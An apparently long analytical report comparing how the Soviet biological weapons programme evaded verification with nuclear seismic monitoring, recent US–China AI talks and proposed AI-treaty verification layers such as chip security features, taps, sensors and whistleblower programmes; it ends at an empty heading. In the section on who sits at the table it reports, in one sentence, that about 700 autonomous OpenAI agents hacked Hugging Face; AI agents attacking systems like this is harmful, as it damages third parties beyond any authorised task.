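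| Insiders | What the sites were for and who directed them | They were rare, had their own motives and knew only part of the programme |

Visits, intelligence and defectors' accounts strengthened one another. Kelly, who took part in all the trilateral visits, wrote that without a full Soviet declaration the visitors needed intelligence as a baseline for judging what they saw and heard. He called the information from defectors crucial. People who had already talked to Pasechnik could learn much more from a test chamber at Obolensk than Lederberg's group could have.

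Long-term joint work is better evidence than a tour because a false story is harder to keep up for years than for an afternoon. The trilateral statement of 1992 provided for long-term exchanges of scientists, but according to Kelly the governments never carried them out. Joint research after 1992 came closer to this kind of sustained contact. Leitenberg credited American and European aid with opening the Biopreparat and agricultural sites and giving assurance that they had moved to legitimate work.

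Soviet officials wrote their records for one another, so they had less reason to keep up the cover story in them. Outsiders saw few of these papers until long after the programme was exposed. Even the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

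Fieldwork would come first among the evidence on how the people of Sverdlovsk caught anthrax. The victims' locations would have been extremely unlikely if they had eaten bad meat and quite likely if the wind had carried spores from Compound 19. Even so, some Russian officials still say bad meat was the cause, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

Insiders rank highest because they could explain the programme's purpose. Leitenberg wrote in 1996 that the exposure was "essentially the result" of one well-placed defector, rather than of Gorbachev-era arms control treaties or the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Russia has since made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme.

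Foreign contact helped expose the programme in one way neither academy had planned. According to most accounts, Pasechnik defected while travelling abroad. If the Soviet Union had kept all its institute directors at home, he would have found it much harder to reach anyone who could use what he knew.

### Whether the talks were worth having

Critics such as Christopher Davis, Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg say that Western scientists helped hide the programme by making Soviet denials easier to believe. Meselson's public statements about Sverdlovsk support this criticism. But the harm was limited, because the US government kept reporting Soviet violations every year and the CIA did not believe the doctors. Many American biologists had also doubted the government's case before they met any Soviet officials.

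There is no good evidence for a second complaint, that the academies' exchanges gave the weapons institutes technology, though the Soviet delegates certainly wanted Western biotechnology. The programme had at least two other sources, which cancelling the talks would have left open. For *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Rimmington interviewed British bioscience companies that had dealt with Biopreparat. Leitenberg writes that the US Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its own weapons in 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet designers apparently copied them.

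Physicists have made the strongest case for scientific contact. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) urge younger scientists to meet foreign colleagues and look for openings on global problems. They learned that workshops were important for exploring what was possible, and that demonstrations and visits to key sites attracted far more attention than papers. Sagdeev also took part in the 1986 talks on biological weapons. Von Hippel argued earlier, in *Arms Control Physics*, that informal contacts dating back to 1957 gained new significance once Gorbachev came to power. On this view, scientists should keep talking even while relations are bad, so that they are ready when a leader wants to change course.

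This is a good argument, but its best examples are nuclear. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov was a close adviser to Gorbachev, who wanted to show the world that he was serious about ending nuclear tests. But Gorbachev was himself denying the truth about biological weapons, so a well-connected biologist would have had much less to offer the Americans. The academies' talks cost little and produced two laboratory visits and some relationships that were useful after 1992. Much wider access came only after Yeltsin's admission, and money was a large part of the reason.

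Others blame the treaty. Rissanen argued in 2002 that an effective verification mechanism would leave less room for loose accusations and give states a legitimate way to investigate and act. Kelly wrote that it was easy to break the BWC in secret because there were no procedures for checking compliance. On this view, it is unfair to blame a few visiting scientists for failing to do the work of inspectors.

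That is largely right, but the Soviet Union probably would not have accepted a treaty with inspections in 1972. Leitenberg notes that it would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm Conference of 1986 and the missile treaty of December 1987. Both came in the middle of the academies' talks, so the American delegates were meeting their Soviet colleagues just as Moscow was starting to accept foreign inspectors under other agreements. A firm request to see particular biological sites had a better chance of success then than ten years earlier, and a refusal would also have been informative.

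Lederberg thought the main difficulty was the biology itself. In Moscow he named four problems: defining forbidden work, verifying its absence, the speed of biotechnology, and breakout. The National Academy of Sciences summary records his view that definition might be a graver problem than verification, because a plant for forbidden production could be fairly small and hard to tell from permitted research. NTI similarly says of Russia today that any country with a significant drug and biotechnology industry has people and equipment it could turn to weapons. Kelly found that every site he visited in Russia could have been used for permitted or forbidden work.

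The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, some with hardened buildings and explosive test chambers. Informed visitors recognised much of this once they got inside. The biological nature of the work made the programme hard to identify from satellite images or conversations, but it doesn't explain why foreigners had no right to enter the buildings.

The missing inspections and the difficulty of biology explain most of the failure. The talks seem to have done modest harm and good. The Americans' main mistake was to rely on sincere people to vouch for things those people had never been allowed to see.

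### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the summer of 1986, while Meselson was preparing to hear the doctors' account in Moscow, other American scientists were installing instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock that seismologists can detect thousands of kilometres away. They can use these waves to estimate the explosion's size and distinguish it from an earthquake.

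Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and President Reagan declined to join him. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist with the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval within a week.

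Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that his group raised about a million dollars in three weeks. The scientists opened their first station on 9 July and had three running by the end of August, each about 200 km from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They later placed high-frequency seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Teams from both countries operated the stations together.

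The project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a nuclear test ban, and its methods took possible cheating into account. Cochran cites a study by Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick, who assumed that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They estimated that 40 high-frequency seismic stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could still verify a ban on tests above one kiloton. Early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with their assumptions about how well seismic waves travelled.

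After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test to shut down and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran defended the arrangement, saying that its purpose was to show that scientists could detect secret tests, and that his group was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests for the first time. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an inspector enforcing a real ban could not let the host switch off the instruments.

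The Reagan administration also obstructed the project. Moscow had promised to admit the American scientists even if the United States refused the Soviet ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* (1986). The administration then limited the Soviet seismologists to seven days and barred them from the American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. Cochran, who was not a neutral observer, thought the administration was afraid of what the research would show about a test ban. But it was not hiding secret tests from these visitors, so this is another case of a government restricting access without cheating.

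Seismic data could also clear an accused country. The US government had accused the Soviet Union of testing above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. But the rock under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Cochran reports that the evidence of a violation disappeared once seismologists corrected for this properly. Smith, in *Geosciences*, describes a suspicious tremor near another Soviet test site on 1 August 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium. Regional measurements were inconclusive, but data from distant stations showed that it was an earthquake. A Soviet denial could not have settled the question, because officials would have denied a secret test whether or not there had been one.

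Even a guided visit could be informative when it showed visitors physical features that the hosts could hardly disguise. In 1987 Velikhov took an American group to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which Washington said violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Von Hippel and his co-authors recall that its receivers were spaced for a wavelength too long to direct a missile battle, and that the building could not have withstood nearby nuclear explosions. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar. That made it less alarming but still illegal, because the treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of the country. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later.

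### Why biologists could not do the same

A few dozen seismic stations can monitor a whole country for underground explosions, including at undeclared sites, but a biological weapons plant gives off no comparable signal. To watch for forbidden cultures, scientists would have needed to know about every suspect building and get permission to put instruments inside it. Even at Sverdlovsk, after dozens of people had died, satellites and intercepted signals had given American analysts only what the National Security Archive calls "possibly corroborative signs".

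Even with instruments inside the building, inspectors would have struggled to tell whether the work was banned. A nuclear explosion above the agreed limit is a violation whatever the scientists intended. But a sample containing anthrax might come from a weapons line or from a vaccine laboratory, and the BWC allows vaccine work. Inspectors would have to compare the amount of anthrax and the equipment with the stated purpose, and their hosts could object that sampling would expose commercial or defence secrets. Soviet officials did argue with the visitors about samples in 1991.

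Nuclear production also leaves more durable evidence than biological production. Von Hippel and his co-authors describe Steve Fetter's method for estimating a reactor's lifetime plutonium production from changes in trace elements in its graphite. A biological plant has no comparable record of its past output. Its staff can sterilise the vessels between the announcement of a visit and the visit itself, and the long negotiations before January 1991 gave them months to do so.

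The Sverdlovsk accident was an exception because it left evidence outside the facility that scientists could still find thirteen years later, but a verification system cannot rely on accidents to reveal violations.

Physicists had trouble with hidden stocks too. In July 1989 a Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* from up to 70 metres away. American and Soviet scientists also worked out a way to verify that warheads had been taken apart. The US Department of Energy did not dispute the method but questioned the value of verifying that some warheads had been destroyed when nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many there were.

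## US–China talks on AI and the question of trust, 2024–2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of this requires either country to limit or slow its AI development, open a laboratory, or disclose what its companies are building, so officials have not yet had to deal with hidden stocks. But people in both countries already disagree about whether the other government would negotiate honestly.

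### The official record

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

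The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw it partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Neither aim is dishonest, but a delegation that came to stabilise relations can be satisfied with the talks even if nobody answered the technical questions.

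In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither government can check whether the other is honouring it, though each has strong reasons of its own to honour it.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and the two governments went more than two years without official AI talks. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) found this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose unprecedented cyberattack capabilities worried officials in both capitals. President Trump visited Beijing the following month, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree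 on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments.

Those talks began in New York on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the meeting was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations. Economic officials were thus handling a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

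Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements afterwards. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It promised another exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China made the same promises about AI, except that it set the next exchange for "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

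These passages do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), listed what the November round would have to settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. It also called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had not been enough time for such details in September.

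On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

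Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial agreement, but that agreement is unconfirmed and fits poorly with Trump's warning.

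It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, but by early December neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result. Officials may have postponed it, or they may have counted the technical conversations or the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, which the loose American wording would allow. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, at the G20 summit of large economies.

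### How much trust each step needs

Talks, an alert channel and a limit on AI development expose a government to very different losses if the other side is dishonest.

| Step | What each government relies on | What a dishonest partner could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Hearing something useful | Waste time or give a false picture | Agreed, with a first round in September |
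| Incident channel | Someone sending true alerts and answering calls | Stay silent, or pass off an attack as an accident | Agreed, but without published rules |
| Limit on development | The other country holding back too | Take the lead in secret | Not agreed |

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose an agreement brings a benefit *B* if the other side keeps to it and a loss *L* if the other side cheats, compared with having no agreement. If *p* is the chance of cheating, the agreement is worth making when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means when

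*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

In an example with invented numbers, talks might bring a benefit of 4 if the other side is honest and a loss of 1 if it is not. They would be worth holding if the chance of dishonesty were below 80%. A limit on development might bring a benefit of 10 if the other side complies, but a loss of 90 if it cheats and gains a decisive lead. A government should then refuse the limit unless it puts the chance of cheating below 10%.

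Much of the argument over AI limits is about these numbers. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race endangers both countries will put the benefit of a limit much higher. If the benefit were 60 instead of 10, the same government could accept a 40% chance of cheating. Verification also changes the result, mainly by reducing the loss, because a government that discovers cheating early still has time to respond.

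Kissinger could accept an unverifiable ban on biological weapons in 1971 because he thought the US would lose little if the Soviets cheated. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it would lose so little if the other cheated on an AI agreement.

The incident channel would go further than talks but stop short of a limit. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said it does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Another Tsinghua scholar warned that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, according to a summary by AI Safety China. A government whose system had malfunctioned would have a selfish reason to send a true alert, because it would want to avoid retaliation.

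That reason is weaker when an accident affects only the country where it happens. The Soviet government had little to gain from disclosing the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, because it killed Soviet citizens and pointed to a banned programme. A government might likewise have little to gain from reporting an AI accident inside a secret military project. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other country would notice anyway. A penalty for failing to report, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested, would do little about incidents that nobody outside the country had heard of.

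Even an honest government may not answer a call in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts to explain the accident. The new channel is meant to carry this kind of message. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but he doubted whether the two countries would use it effectively.

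### The dispute over good faith

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects Beijing not to negotiate honestly on AI safety. People who share his view can point to some evidence. Chinese leaders want Washington to relax its controls on advanced chips and have objected to safety measures that could stop China from catching up, so they have a reason to use safety talks for bargaining. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

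This shows that Beijing has its own interests and that Washington does not trust it. It is weaker evidence of how Chinese officials would behave on a narrow subject such as accidents. A government might bargain hard over chips and tolerate copying by its companies, yet still report a runaway AI system truthfully because it feared the consequences of staying silent.

Former American officials defend the talks for reasons that do not depend on Chinese honesty. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

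Her argument is strongest when the aim is to learn how Chinese officials think. In the Soviet case, Lederberg glimpsed an old suspicion in Moscow through Ivanov's questions about American private companies, even though the talks revealed nothing about Biopreparat. American negotiators might similarly learn which AI risks worry their Chinese counterparts, which would be useful even if the Chinese side kept its military work secret. But a Chinese official who read Chu's remarks would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

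Many supporters of dialogue come from institutions that organise it. Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, for example, have long held Track II talks on AI together. These scholars know the subject and the people well, but have a professional interest in believing such contact is useful. Even so, the scholar in AI Safety China's summary called a sweeping framework for co-operation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

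People who favour the talks also disagree about whether trust must come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun's view of the alert channel implies that practical steps should come first. The Soviet experience supports Sun. Years of increasingly friendly meetings between the academies gave the Americans more confidence in their Soviet colleagues, but very little evidence about the weapons programme.

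### Chinese doubts about the United States

Beijing also has reasons to question American good faith. According to Chen, Chinese officials think the main problem is a "zero sum" attitude in Washington, which hopes to widen its lead. American statements support this reading. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development on safety grounds, but also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. A Chinese reader could see the essay as sincere concern about the technology or as a plan to slow everyone down while the Americans are ahead.

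Trump's public position has also been hard to reconcile with his government's diplomacy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that he told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, two days after Bessent had proposed the alert system. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder which policy Bessent represented, and whether the next president would keep it, since the Geneva channel had already lapsed once.

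The most concrete grievance is over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports fresh friction over them shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Washington defends such controls on national security grounds and has kept them out of the AI incident proposal, so it is asking Beijing to co-operate on safety while the policy Beijing objects to most continues unchanged. Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar complaint to the UN Security Council in September, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

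Neither these doubts about the United States nor the distillation charge against China proves dishonesty. Xi's language about human control sounds more co-operative than Trump's, but it is easy to say and fits both a sincere policy and a wish to look responsible.

### Biological talks that broke down

Secrecy has recently hindered another US–China dialogue. Talks between the two countries' defence officials on biological research reportedly broke down after the Americans asked questions in 2019. The subject was sensitive partly because of US allegations about China's past offensive biological weapons programme.

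The breakdown is hard to interpret because honest governments also refuse to answer questions. The Chinese side might have been protecting banned work, or defensive research of the kind the United States also kept secret before 2001.

An honest official can usually answer a question about a published paper or a declared laboratory, but may walk out if accused of breaking a treaty. AI talks could fail in the same way the first time a delegate asks about a particular military system. If the governments agreed beforehand on which questions both would answer, a later refusal would be easier to interpret.

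Analysts of the AI talks more often use other precedents, such as the Belgrade bombing, the Geneva meeting and past climate dialogues. The history of Biopreparat gives negotiators in both countries a reason to ask what their counterparts are in a position to know, though it does not show what China is doing now.

### Who is at the table

Bessent and He are senior enough to commit their governments, but they work mainly on the economy. Neither job requires detailed knowledge of secret military AI projects, so a sincere assurance from either man would not rule out such a project. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese team for the earlier dialogue had support from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Officials from those bodies probably know more about what Chinese AI companies are doing, but not necessarily about what the armed forces are doing.

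Private companies in both countries build many of the most advanced AI models, so their staff may know about a dangerous capability or an accident before any official does. The Soviet talks did not have this difficulty. In July 2026 a group of about 700 autonomous AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar attack hit a Chinese company, American officials could send a prompt and accurate alert only if the agents' developer had told them what happened. Yet Lim and Kok point out that the proposed system has no role for the private sector.

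Company leaders are also asking outsiders to trust them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. A Chinese official has no obvious way to check that, and an American official might not either. At the same meeting, Roytburg reports, Amodei suggested that countries first agree on something small, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's promises and finally set up a worldwide alert system, though the US and China have begun with the alerts.

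## Checking an AI agreement against a state that hides work

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would have to check that declared data centres kept to the limits and that neither country was doing forbidden work anywhere else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this down into four claims to test:

- The declared work took place as described, so a model really came from the stated data and code.
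- The declared work follows the rules.
- Nobody ran other large jobs in the declared data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of AI chips.

If all four claims are true, there has been no large violation, meaning one that runs thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. But a state that wanted to cheat would break whichever claim was hardest to check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would hide a data centre, and its risk of getting caught would be about 20%.

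Checks on declared sites posed little threat to the Soviet programme. Even a perfect inspection of the five military laboratories that the Soviet Union declared in 1987 might have missed most of the programme, because Biopreparat's institutes were not among them.

Inspectors can check a declared site by comparing it with a written description, but to rule out undeclared sites they must either search a whole country or control something that every such site needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that the Biological Weapons Convention relied too heavily on states' reports about themselves.

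### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. Each could in principle test all four claims, so the system could still work if one layer failed. Three layers use equipment in or around the chips, and three rely on people. The table combines Baker and colleagues' assessment with estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assume strong political support.

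| Layer | What it observes | Who observes it | Maturity | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that each chip runs | Inspectors, from records the chips sign | Early versions exist, probably not secure enough against a state | Work on chips without the features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Inspectors, with devices both sides have examined | Small pilots | Traffic that does not pass a tap, and sites without taps |
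| Sensors and repeated calculations | Power use, and whether declared results are repeatable | Inspectors, with their own trusted computers | Important technical problems unsolved | Jobs smaller than the measurement error, and sites without sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches and false declarations that staff know about | Employees, reporting to inspectors | Possible within a year | Work known only to a few loyal people |
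| Interviews | Contradictions between staff and declarations | Inspectors | Possible within a year | Anything the interviewees do not know or conceal well |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites, purchases and orders | Each government's own agencies | Already in use | Whatever the agencies fail to find |

Security features in the chips would give the most precise evidence. A chip would start only with approved system software, which would sign a record of the code, data and model behind each result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted while the chip runs a program that both sides have approved. An American inspector could then test a Chinese model for dangerous abilities and see only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic.

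The inspected state would own the chips and might also have made them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough under those conditions. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at the price they assume.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can add them to existing data centres as separate devices. A tap records a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design, since a tap could also be used to spy. The most complete version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

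With sensors, inspectors would estimate from power use how much computing a site had done, rerun random pieces of the declared jobs to see whether they got the same results, and check whether the jobs added up to the estimate. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the measurements had an error of 5%, inspectors could not account for about 360,000 chip-hours, the amount 500 chips provide in a month. The method therefore suits agreements that can tolerate small violations.

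Engineers have started to build some of this equipment. Amodo, which makes tools for pacing AI development, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools. Amodo was testing taps and repeated calculations on one rack, or cabinet, of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, had authorised a government-funded team to attack its test system and publish the failures. That is the right way to test equipment meant for use against a hostile state. But Amodo's test used only one rack, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

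### Following the chips

Equipment installed at declared sites would not reveal a data centre that a state had never declared. To find one, Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for buildings. Companies are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so inspectors can no longer assume that only very large buildings matter. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register new chips at those factories, count random samples at data centres, and install cameras to check that the chips were not moved.

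Scher and Thiergart think a chip registry could be running within a year. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years. The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and apparently no central record. China also makes chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as foreign ones.

The Soviet programme had no bottleneck comparable to AI chips. Alibek equipped a laboratory at Berdsk largely with standard American and British machines, and microbes reproduce by themselves. A system for tracking fermentation vessels would have had to include breweries and vaccine makers. AI chips have fewer owners and fewer uses than fermentation vessels, although the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work.

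*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on tracking chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites).

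The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, so they accept very intrusive controls. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A government less worried about extinction would probably want a higher threshold and fewer inspections.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Many of them would need the suspected state's help. National technical means need little or no access, inspections need the state's approval, and hardware methods need rules about the chips. Before 1991, Western governments studying Biopreparat had only national technical means and the accounts of people who had left the Soviet Union.

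### Protecting people who report hidden work

Secret AI projects would still need staff. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited for work on OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many people who built the data centres or supplied the chips. Any of them might notice something that didn't match an official declaration.

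The more people who know about a violation, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, with 30 people. With 300, it is about 95%.

In the Soviet Union, the chance that any one worker would reveal the programme must have been far lower. Tens of thousands of people worked for it, yet nobody gave the West a detailed account of Biopreparat until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Most of the staff did not know the purpose of their work, and those who did had nobody they could safely tell.

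Baker and colleagues try to address both obstacles. They propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away. Employees would also check the official declarations about their own work and report anything wrong.

An employee could therefore expose a violation without knowing it was one, as the staff who mentioned smallpox at Koltsovo in 1991 may have done. Under an AI agreement, an engineer might mention an ordinary training job without realising that the company had left it out of its declaration.

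Whistleblowers would also need refuge after reporting. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They also want international inspectors to be able to interview AI staff, with guarantees of safety. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism. The draft treaty of November 2025 relies on whistleblowers and interviews to enforce its limits on research, because power meters cannot detect a new algorithm.

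A guarantee of asylum would help people like Pasechnik, who had to find his own way to British officials while abroad. It might also be one of the hardest provisions to negotiate, because Washington and Beijing would each have to let their own citizens tell foreigners about secret projects, and each would suspect the other of using the interviews to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions in advance and letting employees tell their own government if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. Because some of their proposed incentives could attract false accusations, they would pay rewards only for reports that others could confirm.

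These protections may become less useful as AI systems do more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest training automated engineers to report violations themselves. Scher and Thiergart propose models that refuse to help break international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably make 2024's systems do this, but that it might be extremely difficult with much more capable ones.

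### Soviet methods and the proposed answers

A group of Chinese and Western researchers published its own survey five days after the Shenzhen summit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three approaches that they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names correspond roughly to mechanisms in the other proposals:

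- Oversight suggests inspectors and auditors who examine records and question staff. It could start soonest, but it would miss what the staff did not know.
- Proof suggests technical evidence, such as signed records or repeated calculations, that a declared computation took place as described. It could be very exact, but it would miss a computation that nobody declared.
- Infrastructure suggests checks on chips, power and buildings. Inspectors could use them to look for undeclared computing, though they would learn less about its purpose.

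Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that the two countries would need more research and testing to find acceptable arrangements. Their paper still matters because Chinese and Western researchers have agreed on a common vocabulary for the problem.

The next table matches four features of the Soviet programme with the AI checks most relevant to them.

| Soviet feature | Relevant AI check | How much it would help |
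|---|---|---|
| Civilian cover | Signed records, network taps and repeated calculations | A lot at monitored sites, because inspectors would examine the work itself and not the owner's description |
| Compartmentation | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Somewhat, because staff could report a false declaration without knowing the whole project |
| Guided visits | Permanent sensors, cameras and random samples | A lot, because hosts could no longer prepare a few rooms for a known date |
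| Undeclared sites | Chip tracking, intelligence and challenge inspections | Least certain, especially for chips sold before tracking began |

The ratings assume that the equipment works and that the inspected state lets inspectors install it. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but the three that rely on people share a weakness. If very few people know about a project, whistleblowers, interviewers and intelligence officers all have fewer chances to learn of it, so these three layers together provide less assurance than three unrelated ones would.

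### What outsiders can already see

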